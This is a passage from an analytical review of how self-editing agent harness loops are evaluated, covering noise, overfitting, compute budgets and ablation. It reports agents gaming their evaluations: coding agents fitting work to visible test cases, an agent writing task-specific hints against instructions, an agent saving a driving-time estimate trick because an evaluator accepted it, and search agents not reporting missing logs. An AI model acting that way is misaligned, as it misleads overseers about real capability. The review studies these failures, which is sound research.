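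ZayxShawn found the same pattern on SVAMP, another arithmetic benchmark, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. When no gain was planted, greedy acceptance kept 12 to 16 edits per run on these benchmarks, and 67% to 93% of those edits were false, while PACE kept none.

The experiments are weaker evidence for betting in particular. An ordinary fixed-size paired test matched PACE when the gain was present, and it also accepted less than one edit per run when there was none. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairing the results and requiring strong evidence. Betting mainly saves work by stopping early. At 1.5B, PACE used 1,712 problem evaluations, compared with 2,080 for the greedy gate.

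The planted gain was also very large. With a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept were harmful. A 5-point gain would be much harder to detect. If the two versions disagreed on 15% of the tasks, a 40-task test would produce about six disagreements, and even a candidate that won every disagreement would need eight to be accepted.

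### Errors over a whole run

The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. If each decision independently carried the full 5% risk, the chance of accepting at least one would be over 99%.

To keep that chance below 5% for the whole run, the gate could divide its error budget among the 100 decisions. The wealth threshold would then rise from 20 to 2,000, and a candidate would need at least 19 wins. ZayxShawn tried a different correction, which controls the share of false discoveries across rounds, but at a strict setting it missed even the large planted improvement. PACE therefore guarantees an error rate only for each decision, not for the whole run. That guarantee also assumes the validation tasks are still a fair test of the candidate, which becomes less true as the loop reuses them.

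Some self-editing systems have no gate, so luck affects them through whatever they store. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable procedures from successful tasks. They ran GPT-5-mini on long sequences of web-browsing tasks and repeated each sequence three times under identical conditions.

The best and worst runs on 180 GitLab tasks differed by 4.4 percentage points even without memory, and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across 12 task domains and both memory systems, the spread between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

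In one set of map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load a route, so the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance. The evaluator occasionally accepted the estimate, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. The earlier in a given run the agent saved this lesson, the more often it retrieved it later. The agent can also learn a bad lesson when the evaluator wrongly rejects a correct answer. When the evaluator rejected "$0.00" because the expected answer was "0", the agent saved advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

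The average benefit of memory was hard to distinguish from luck. Over three runs, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, from 54.8% to 56.3%. If memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time ($p = 0.23$). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and $p$ fell to 0.07, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level.

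Task order affected the results more than memory. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks, on which the agent without memory passes about 75%, and moves to tasks on which it passes fewer than 40%. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain over the agent without memory became an average loss of 4.5 points. But on VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead in both shuffled orders.

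The researchers then gave the memory writer the grading rubric, records of failed actions and a warning against unsupported strategies. Under one shuffled order, the pass rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% achieved by the agent with no memory.

These results mean that the whole loop has to be run more than once to show that it works, preferably with the tasks in a different order. Testing the final version many times removes the luck in that version's score, but not the luck in how the loop arrived at it. One pass through WebArena cost Ye and colleagues about $25.

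### A gate that usually says no

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) combines paired tests with a final check on fresh tasks. Its agent edits its own weights rather than its harness, but the same kind of checks could also screen harness edits. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, performs simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Between work periods, during what the researchers call nights, it looks for a recurring failure, writes an edit and compares the edited model with the previous version on the same tasks and random seeds.

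The system tells the agent to treat any difference within two standard errors as noise. If the agent would still keep an edit, it can request one confirmation test on 256 tasks that it couldn't use in its earlier tests that night.

The agent ended three of the four nights by withdrawing its edits. On the first and third nights, it found nothing that clearly helped and didn't ask for a confirmation. On the fourth, its own tests showed more tasks succeeding, but the increase was never more than two standard errors, and the confirmation showed no improvement.

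The edit from the second night addressed wasted steps, in which the model used up its token limit before choosing an action. It cut the share of wasted steps by 6.3 points in the confirmation and by 6.4 points on held-out tasks. These two figures should be close when the tasks used to confirm an edit played no part in choosing it. Across 48 random seeds per task, the share of held-out tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points.

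On the held-out tasks, the edited model succeeded where the original failed in 15.5% of paired attempts, and the reverse happened in 11.9%. With that much disagreement, a 256-task test of completion has a standard error of about 3.3 points, almost as large as the real gain of 3.6. Each attempt contains many steps, so the share of wasted steps had a standard error of only 1.1 points. The agent therefore had to show a clear fall in wasted steps and no clear fall in completion.

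By the same arithmetic, the confirmation on the fourth night couldn't rule out a small real gain in completion. Four nights, with one accepted edit, are also too few to show this gate's error rate.

### A record that cannot fall

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports a steady improvement that is much harder to interpret. Its loop edits a harness for legal work and was tested on ten difficult tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark that grades legal documents against detailed checklists. The loop started from an empty harness, ran all ten tasks at each of ten steps, and kept a new version only if it beat the best score so far. With GPT-5.4-mini, the best score rose from 45.3% to 55.8%.

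This record could not fall, because the gate discards every lower score. Individual candidates' scores swung by several points between steps, and Geng and Liu write that the gate "converts this noise into a monotone, non-decreasing climb". Scoring a single unchanged harness ten times would also produce a climb under this gate, so the climb does not by itself show that the loop is accumulating useful edits, as Geng and Liu conclude.

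The ten tasks contain 545 checklist items, which allows a rough estimate of how much luck could raise the score. If the agent passed each item independently about half the time, the total score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and luck alone would put the best of ten scores an average of 3.3 points above the first. Items from the same legal matter probably tend to pass or fail together, which would increase the standard deviation. It would have to be about 6.8 points for luck alone to produce an average climb of 10.5 points. Luck therefore probably explains some of the rise, but the published figures don't show how much.

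Geng and Liu also point out that a second loop, using Claude Haiku 4.5, finished within 0.4 points of the first. Both scores are the highest each loop had reached on the same ten tasks, so their similarity doesn't show that either gain would hold up in a new test.

The full benchmark is better evidence for the harness, but not for the ten-step climb. Across 1,251 legal matters, adding Parthenon to the same model raised the share of checklist items passed from 68.2% to 82.0%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the harness in that comparison had 1,251 skills, one for each matter, and more than 2,300 entries of legal knowledge, which is more than ten steps with a few edits each could have built.

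Geng and Liu don't report a second score for the harness that reached 55.8%. Scoring it and the empty harness several times each on the same ten tasks would show how much of the 10.5-point gain was real. They could also run the ten steps without edits to see how much the best score rises by chance.

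## Do the gains hold on new tasks and at equal computing cost?

Repeated runs average out luck in a score, but they can't reveal overfitting, because a gain that depends on the loop's own tasks reappears whenever those tasks are rerun.

### An edit that fits its tasks

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents. In one task, the coding agent received a working agent and tried to raise its score on PinchBench, an agent benchmark. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote rules that searched a task for keywords and applied a playbook for the matching category. The categories came from the development tasks. V4-Pro's version gained 59.4 points on those tasks and lost 15.1 on held-out ones, while V4-Flash's version gained 8.1 and lost 15.2.

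Rules like these can be harmful as well as unhelpful. When a new task happens to contain the keyword, the agent gets a playbook written for a different job and might have managed better without one.

Telling the agent to avoid such edits may not be enough. In an experiment Henry Pan ran in May 2026, the agent wrote task-specific hints into its harness even though it had been told not to.

AgentSWE gives some idea of how often coding agents fit their work to the cases they can see. In ten of its 25 tasks the coding agent must build a new agent, in ten it must add features to an existing one such as OpenHands or Aider, and in five it must raise a benchmark score. It sees only the requirements and some development cases. The researchers then freeze what it delivers and test it on held-out cases. In the main comparison, five models attempted every task. AI agents labelled the failures, and the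 researchers reviewed the labels. According to these labels, the coding agent fitted its work to the visible cases in 13 of the 33 feature-adding runs that delivered anything, and in 14 of the 25 score-raising runs.

The score-raising tasks most resemble a self-editing loop, although in them one agent edits another. On average, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on development cases and 1.8 on held-out cases, even though both sets came from the same pool. Part of the difference is probably luck, because the system delivers the version with the highest development score. Nine of the 25 versions scored below the agent they started from.

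The gap was much larger for agents built from scratch. Eleven of those runs ended development with scores of at least 90, but their agents averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. Overfitting explains only part of this gap. The two development cases cover a small part of the requirements, the held-out cases were designed to test the rest, and many of the delivered agents crashed or ran out of time.

Doubling the number of development cases from two to four didn't solve the problem when Wang, Qian and colleagues tried zero, two and four cases on two tasks, with three builds each. For an agent that translates scientific PDFs, the held-out score was 0 with no cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For one that makes slides, the scores were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Three builds are too few to show that four cases are worse than two.

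### Gains that stay within one benchmark

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a loop on 120 tasks from the legal benchmark Harvey LAB, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent's model. They tested the resulting harness on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). They compared an unrestricted search with their own method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), which limits both the edits the loop proposes and those it accepts.

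| Harness | Harvey LAB, tasks used in the search | Harvey LAB, other tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI (both limits) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

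Unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on the tasks used in the search, 2.0 on the 40 held-out Harvey LAB tasks and 0.6 on the other benchmarks. Testing only on the held-out Harvey LAB tasks would have suggested that more than half of the gain carried over to new tasks, but less than a fifth carried over to the other benchmarks.

The harnesses help explain this. Xia and colleagues also ran four existing methods from the same starting point, and Meta-Harness scored highest of the four on the search tasks, at 93.0. Its final harness contained a 730-word work method, which began with a notice to the agent that the grader would read only the file and score the document against a strict item-by-item rubric. The method named no task, so it helped on seen and unseen Harvey LAB tasks alike. On the other three benchmarks, it raised the average by only 0.9 points.

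Another method, TTHE, accumulated about 8,500 words of standing instructions. Roughly 1,000 of those words apply only when the agent has to produce a marked-up revision of a document, but the agent reads them on every task. TTHE gained 1.7 points on the search tasks and lost 1.7 on the other benchmarks.

### Limiting how far an edit can go

Regularization is the practice of restricting a model's complexity so that it can't fit every quirk of its data. RRSI applies the idea to harness edits. The loop can change any part of the harness, but it can combine only a limited number of separate edits in one candidate. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

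$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min}) \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. In the Harvey LAB runs, this started at 3, was 2 halfway through and ended at 1. Early candidates could therefore try several changes together, while the effect of a late one was easier to attribute. The limit counts edits rather than lines, so a single edit can still be long.

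The proposer also receives a record of every tested edit, including failed ones. If the score stops improving for three rounds, the system reserves one of the round's two candidates for a part of the harness that the loop hasn't yet edited.

Before a candidate is tested, a critic model reads the changed code and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. The candidate's score can then fall below the best score so far by only a small margin. Xia and colleagues set the margin by running the unchanged starting harness repeatedly and measuring how much its score varied.

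The gate limits how much extra computing a candidate can use based on its gain. In the coding runs, the agent made 178 attempts per evaluation, and a candidate whose gain exceeded the noise margin could use 10% more tokens plus another 25% for each additional pass. A gain of seven passes therefore allowed an increase of up to 185%. In the first round, the gate accepted a checking step that gained seven passes. It rejected a similar step that used 26% more tokens and gained three passes, which was within the noise margin. If a component brings no gain for several rounds, the system prompts the proposer to delete it.

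On Harvey LAB, the loop tested 32 candidates over 20 rounds and accepted four edits. RRSI gained the least of any method on the search tasks but the most on the other benchmarks. The limits on proposals and on acceptance both contributed, since removing either raised the score on the search tasks and lowered the average on the other benchmarks. When Xia and colleagues repeated the full method from scratch, it averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, compared with 43.6 originally.

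The gains also appeared on benchmarks graded by unit tests or simulators rather than by a language model. A harness that RRSI developed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 82.0 to 83.8, and one developed on engineering design tasks raised the score on another engineering benchmark from 17.7 to 22.0.

It is less clear which rules matter most. In the coding run, the critic screened 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, because its description named the wrong component. It never caught a leaked task detail in that run, so the gain on SWE-bench Verified can't be due to catching leaks. The critic may still have discouraged leaks, or the proposer may rarely have written any.

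### Why a validation set wears out

RRSI uses the same tasks to write and select its edits. Separate validation tasks help, but as Wei and colleagues pointed out, the gate's decisions still depend on those tasks even if the proposer never sees a trace from them. Each new edit builds on the ones that passed, so the harness can gradually fit the validation tasks too.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that shows how strong this effect can be. A competitor submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, then combines the submissions that scored above half by majority vote. With 200 questions and 200 random submissions, the best single submission will score about 60% on average and the majority vote about 71%, but both would score 50% on new questions.

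The best single submission is an example of the winner's curse from the previous section. The other 11 points come from using the scores to build something new. A loop does something similar when it merges edits that each passed on the same validation tasks. The effect should be weaker for a harness, since an edit usually can't change each task's result independently, but the effect grows in the same way with the number of tests.

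In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) found the same problem in ordinary data analysis. They generated a training set and a holdout set, each with 10,000 examples and 10,000 attributes, and labelled every example at random. They then built a classifier from attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets. With 500 attributes, it scored about 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

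Their solution, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's questions so that the analyst never sees the holdout directly. For each question, it compares the answer from the training set with the answer from the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, which means the analyst has overfitted, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them expose overfitting.

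Blum and Hardt's solution is simpler. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, announces a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. The random submissions in the attack would then reveal little, because few of them would produce a new number. The error in the best announced score is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

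for $k$ submissions on $n$ examples. Extra submissions cost little, because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm.

The formula also shows why agent benchmarks are too small for this guarantee. Before a constant factor, it gives about 11 percentage points for 20 submissions on 10,000 examples, but 52 points for the same number on 50 tasks, which rules out almost nothing. A gate that reports only "accept" or "reject" and requires a clear margin should still leak less than one that reports every score. RRSI reveals more than such a gate because its proposer sees the measured effect of every past edit. It can also accept a candidate whose score is within the noise if the candidate uses fewer tokens. Xia and colleagues cite Dwork and colleagues as a reason for caution, but RRSI's rules don't carry the same guarantee.

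The surest protection is to use the held-out tasks once, after the loop has finished. Held-out tasks also become validation tasks if a researcher sees a poor score, adjusts the loop and tests on them again.

### What held-out tasks can miss

A held-out set can overlap with the tasks used in the search. Xia and colleagues had to exclude part of one engineering benchmark because it reused tasks from their development set. Shah and Kathrotia recommend taking development tasks from outside sources, filtering out any that overlap with the test set, and freezing the harness before the final test. A filter can catch copied tasks, but it would have missed the problem with Meta-Harness, where different tasks shared the same grading scheme.

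Even without any overlap, the test may not resemble the agent's later work. Suppose an edit raises scores by 10 points on short tasks and lowers them by 10 on long ones. If 80% of the held-out tasks are short, the average held-out score rises by 6 points. If only 20% of the users' tasks are short, the average score on those tasks falls by 6 points, even though the held-out measurement was correct for its own mix of tasks.

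*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve harnesses, is designed so that its validation and evaluation tasks respond similarly to harness changes. This makes it easier to compare the models fairly, but the benchmark can't measure how a harness performs on tasks that respond differently, where the edits from unrestricted search helped little.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

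Even a gain that carries over to new work may not justify the loop. RRSI's final harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from the extra computing. An agent with the original harness might have done as well if it had tried again.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and started each with a harness that had only a command-line tool. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task:

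- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** makes one attempt after another, each informed by a summary of the last.
- **Harness evolution** runs all the tasks, edits the shared harness and repeats, for five versions in total.
- **Harness scaling** edits the harness separately for each task, so it doesn't produce a harness for general use.

For harness evolution, they used an existing method called AHE and turned off its search of outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. They ran everything both with and without access to the benchmark's unit tests, which check whether the agent has completed a task. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs per setting.

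| Method | Without unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without the tests, the model had to judge its own work. Parallel sampling improved the results for all three models. Harness evolution scored 0.8 points below the starting harness on average, entirely because of GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The average drop is too small to show that the loop did damage, because the unchanged starting harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one setting and 56.9% in the other, a difference of 2.5 points due to chance.

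### What pass@1 means when tests pick the answer

With unit tests, parallel sampling scores more than 12 points higher than harness evolution on pass@1, but its score is really a pass@5. Pass@1 is normally the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five does. Parallel sampling used the unit tests to choose which of its five attempts to submit, and the same tests then graded that attempt. It was therefore certain to submit a correct attempt if any of the five passed, so its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 82.0%.

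Harness evolution instead used the tests to help write and choose a harness. Its pass@1 then measured single attempts, without a test to pick the best one. The 82.0% score therefore reflects five checked attempts, while the 69.7% score reflects one unchecked attempt.

The pass@5 figures are a fairer comparison, with a gap of 3 points. For GPT-5.4, harness evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3% to 87.1%. Sequential refinement still did better than both for every model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that harness evolution helps mostly by making several attempts, because a better harness should have raised pass@1 by more than 2.1 points.

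The relevant column depends on the task. A programmer who already has a failing test can let the agent try five times and keep any attempt that passes. For a task with no such test, the relevant comparison is 72.3% with 67.4%, and parallel sampling also does better there.

Comparing methods at equal budgets on the benchmark leaves out one advantage of editing the harness, which is that the search is needed only once. Five rounds of 89 tasks use 445 attempts. After that, the agent needs one attempt per new task, while parallel sampling needs five. If every attempt uses the same compute and writing the edits uses none, harness evolution uses less in total after about 111 new tasks. This saving matters only if the evolved harness is better on new tasks.

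Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average stayed at 63.2%.

They attribute the flat result to severe overfitting, but the evidence for that is limited. In the experiment with unit tests, the loop had gained only 2.1 points in pass@1 even on the tasks it searched, so there was little gain to lose, and a weak search would produce the same result. The final test had only 34 tasks and two runs, so one extra success would move a model's score by about 1.5 points, and a real gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

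RRSI's transfer from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified suggests that a harness can carry over to new coding tasks. RRSI's loop ran for 20 rounds rather than five and used a newer model. Whether the gains hold at equal compute is still unknown, because Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with other ways of editing a harness and not with repeated attempts.

### Games where editing the harness won

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was poorly suited to showing gains. The models already solve most of its tasks with a shell and a short prompt, and companies may have optimised their models for it during training. The researchers therefore used long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback to compare harness scaling, in which the agent edits its harness for the game it is playing, with sequential refinement.

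In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of a visual game by playing it. The score reflects both how much it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, with 2,000 actions per run, the average score rose as the agent gained control over more of its harness:

| Model | Fixed harness | Agent edits memory | Agent edits memory, skills, tools and hooks |
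|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared successive frames, linked game states and marked routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. These gains are too large to dismiss as benchmark noise, although results for individual games varied and a few got worse.

The gains were smaller on five strategy and simulation games from EdgeBench, where each run lasted 12 hours and the system prompted a harness update at least every two hours. The average best score over two runs rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

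Both comparisons used matched budgets, measured in actions for ARC-AGI-3 and in hours for EdgeBench. An action limit doesn't count the tokens an agent uses to write its tools, so the two methods may have used different amounts of computing on ARC-AGI-3. The agents also adapted to one game at a time and kept their best score on that game. This overfitting was intentional, and the results don't show whether a harness built for one game would help with another.

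## Which edits produced the gain?

A harness that scores higher on new tasks at the same cost has improved, but the score measures the whole harness. A gate that accepts or rejects whole candidates can't separate the good edits from the bad ones inside them. Suppose one edit in a candidate adds 6 points, a second does nothing and a third subtracts 2. The candidate scores 4 points higher, so the gate accepts all three edits.

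The loop then keeps the bad edits. The agent reads useless instructions on every later task, and the proposer may imitate a harmful edit because it was part of a success. Anyone who wants to copy the improvement into another agent has to copy all the edits. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists causal evidence for why an edit helped as future work.

The direct way to get such evidence is ablation, which means adding or removing one edit at a time while keeping everything else fixed.

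### Robot agents, edit by edit

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) ablated the results of their own searches. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 edited the harnesses of published robot agents, so one agent improved another. The searches used three methods, ADAS, AFlow and KDLoop, which differ in how they choose what to try next.

The researchers took each edit from harnesses that the searches had selected, added it alone to the original agent, and ran that version three times on simulated episodes that the search had not used. The table gives the changes in success rate on those episodes, in percentage points.

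| Agent and search method | All edits together | Each edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, KDLoop | +5.6 | action concept +5.7, stop gate +0.3 |
| MapGPT, AFlow | +6.6 | elevation deadband +5.2, decision rules −0.2, history tags −3.6 |
| ExploreEQA, KDLoop | +3.3 | answer prior +2.0, sentinel prompt +1.7, sentinel filter +0.7, letter-max −0.6 |
| SmartWay, ADAS | −9.0 | arrival critic +1.0, three-sample vote −7.0 |

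MapGPT follows written directions through simulated buildings, and its original version succeeds in 39.4% of episodes. In both of its candidates, a single edit accounts for most or all of the gain. Both edits make the agent tolerate noise in its elevation readings, and KDLoop's edit also rewrites how the agent describes headings. This repair is unlikely to be a fluke of one search, because the two searches found it independently and coded it differently.

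For SmartWay, another navigation agent, ADAS selected a harness that scored 4.0 points higher than the original on the episodes used in the search but 9.0 points lower on new ones. Most of the loss came from an edit that takes a vote over three samples from the model.

Across the ablations, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.6 and 3.3 points. Given that variation, the action-concept edit's gain of 5.7 points over the original has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is probably real. The effects of +0.3 and −0.2 are indistinguishable from zero.

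The history tags are harder to judge and may do no harm. Their loss of 3.6 points is almost three times the standard error from reruns, but rerunning the same 216 episodes doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of episodes. When Zhou, Lin and colleagues allowed for this, their 95% interval for the full AFlow candidate ran from 1.9 to 11.4 points. An equally wide interval around −3.6 would include zero.

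A single run would be far less reliable. One SmartWay harness scored 43%, 32% and 41% in three runs on the same 100 episodes, so a loop that tested each edit once could easily have missed even the 7-point loss from voting.

The researchers also tried some of the edits on two real robots. MapGPT succeeded in 24 of 48 episodes with the action-concept edit and 18 without it. This 12.5-point gain agrees with the simulations, but its standard error is about 10 points. Two of the ExploreEQA edits produced 19 and 20 successes, compared with 20 for the original.

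### What the search agents believed

Although the search agents could read a log of every episode, they never separated the effect of the elevation repairs from that of the other edits selected alongside them during the search. They often chose their next edit from the overall score without tracing a change in that score to anything the robot agent had done.

To test whether the search agents were reading the logs carefully, Zhou, Lin and colleagues also left out the records of certain model calls in every search on VoxPoser, an agent that controls a robot arm. ADAS and AFlow kept optimising the score without reporting the gap. Only KDLoop reported it, late in the search. A proposer's explanation of why a candidate succeeded is therefore a hypothesis to test, even when the proposer had all the evidence it needed.

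### Adding an edit or removing it

The experiments above are add-one ablations, which put a single edit into the original harness. A leave-one-out ablation starts from the final harness and takes a single edit away. The two methods can give opposite answers, as an example with two edits, A and B, and an original score of 50 shows:

| How the edits relate | A only | B only | Both | Effect of adding A to the original | Effect of A in the final harness |
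|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 53 | 53 | 56 | +3 | +3 |
| Redundant | 56 | 56 | 56 | +6 | 0 |
| Work only together | 50 | 50 | 56 | 0 | +6 |

Two edits are redundant if, for instance, each makes the agent run its tests before it finishes. Add-one ablation then measures a gain of 6 points for each edit, or 12 in total, although the harness gained only 6 from both together. Leave-one-out ablation measures no gain from either, and a team that deleted both because each looked useless would lose all 6 points.

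Some edits work only together, such as when one writes errors to a log and the other tells the agent to read that log. If the pair raises the score by 6 points, add-one ablation shows no gain from either edit because it tests each alone. Leave-one-out ablation attributes the full 6 points to each edit because removing either one eliminates the gain.

Writing $S_0$ for the original score, the disagreement between the two methods is

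$$(S_{AB} - S_B) - (S_A - S_0) = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0.$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between the edits. It is −6 for the redundant pair, +6 for the pair whose edits work only together, and 0 for the independent pair.

Averaging the two effects gives each edit 3 points in all three cases, and these averages always add up to the total gain. With more edits, the exact version of this average is called the Shapley value, and it requires scoring every combination of edits, or 32 versions for five edits. Running both kinds of ablation takes only 12 versions: the original, the final harness, five with one edit added and five with one removed. If an edit's two effects clearly differ, it must interact with at least one other edit, but these 12 scores aren't enough to identify which.

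AFlow's edits to MapGPT may be a real example, since their separate effects add up to +1.4 points but together they gained 6.6. The history tags lowered the score by 3.6 points when added alone, but they might help once the agent handles elevation properly, in which case deleting them would be a mistake. The 5.2-point gap could also be luck, because run-to-run variation gives it a standard error of about 2.8 points. Zhou, Lin and colleagues ran only the add-one ablation, so the obvious next test would be to remove the history tags from the full candidate.

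### Edits that interfere

Interference occurs when one edit undoes or damages the work of another part of the harness. *HarnessX* points out that an edit repairing one kind of failure can silently bring back another.

In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent interference by dividing a harness into five modules, which handle the main loop, tool use, new observations, past context, and deciding when a task is complete. The modules still depend on each other. In the original harness, the agent has to declare a task complete twice before it stops. The main loop counts the declarations and asks for confirmation after the first, and the completion module checks whether the count has reached two. If an edit made the loop reset the count after each message, the agent might never stop on its own, even though the completion module still worked as written.

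The researchers compared three ways of editing the harness with the same budget: editing all five modules together, editing the whole harness without module boundaries, and editing each module separately from the same starting point before combining the results. The last method ended with a round of repairs, in which the agent could remove duplicates and fix conflicts but not add features. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, and the researchers ran each final harness three times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

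| Harness | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 47.6% | 58.4% | 30.3% | 34.7 |
| All modules edited together | 44.2% | 61.8% | 24.7% | 44.3 |
| Whole harness edited, no modules | 46.4% | 64.0% | 24.7% | 29.0 |
| Modules edited separately, then combined | 52.4% | 65.2% | 36.0% | 35.6 |

Editing all the modules together produced a harness that did worse than the starting one. The number of tasks the agent solved at least once rose, but the number it solved on every attempt fell (middle columns). The edits seem to have hurt performance by making the agent less consistent rather than less capable.

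The 3.4-point drop amounts to only nine of 267 attempts. The starting harness passed some attempts and failed others on 25 tasks, and the jointly edited one did so on 33. That inconsistency gives the drop a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval Wu and colleagues report, −3.7 to −1.5, looks much too narrow. Their data therefore don't establish that joint editing harms performance. They are stronger evidence that separate editing works better than joint editing, because those two harnesses differ by 8.2 points. But the comparison appears to rest on one search per method, and another search might produce different edits.

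Each module's edits also raised the score when tested alone, by 1.9, 2.6, 3.0, 2.2 and 1.9 points. These gains add up to 11.6 points, but the combined harness gained only 4.9. The modules may partly repair the same failures. An unlucky starting score could also contribute to the gap, because all five gains are measured from it. If bad luck had lowered that score by 1.5 points, each gain would be 1.5 points too large, and the true sum would be only 4.1.

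The step counts are a clearer sign that the edits interact. Used alone, the edits to observation handling cut the average attempt from 34.7 steps to 22.5, but the combined harness took 35.6. The edits to tool use and the main loop each raised the average to more than 40 steps when used alone, and in combination they seem to have cancelled that reduction. A team that adopted the observation edits for speed would have lost that benefit in the combined harness without any fall in the pass rate.

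### Extra computing, overfitting and the remainder

Ablation needs a list of separate edits, which may no longer exist after a loop has rewritten the same code many times. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain by its source instead. They compare the original harness and the final one with two others that they construct:

- The scaled baseline is the original harness with as much computing per task as the final one. If the final harness makes ten times as many model calls, the original might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. If the final harness uses no extra computing, the scaled baseline is just the original.
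- The neutralised harness is the final harness without the parts that exploit the benchmark, such as stored answers or rules fitted to quirks of its questions.

Write $S_0$ for the original harness's score, $S_{\text{scaled}}$ for the scaled baseline's, $S_{\text{neutral}}$ for the neutralised harness's and $S_{\text{final}}$ for the final harness's. The gain then has three parts:

$$T = S_{\text{scaled}} - S_0, \qquad G = S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{scaled}}, \qquad O = S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{neutral}}.$$

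$T$ is the gain from added computing, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried to separate out by comparing methods at matched budgets. $O$ is the gain from overfitting, and $G$ is the remainder, which may include real improvement. When the three are added, the two constructed scores cancel:

$$T + G + O = S_{\text{final}} - S_0.$$

Suppose a loop raises a score from 50 to 62. The original harness scores 57 when given as much compute as the final one, and the final harness scores 59 without its shortcuts. Extra compute then accounts for $T = 57 - 50 = 7$ points and shortcuts for $O = 62 - 59 = 3$, which leaves $G = 59 - 57 = 2$. At most 2 of the 12 points gained come from harness improvements that might carry over to other work.

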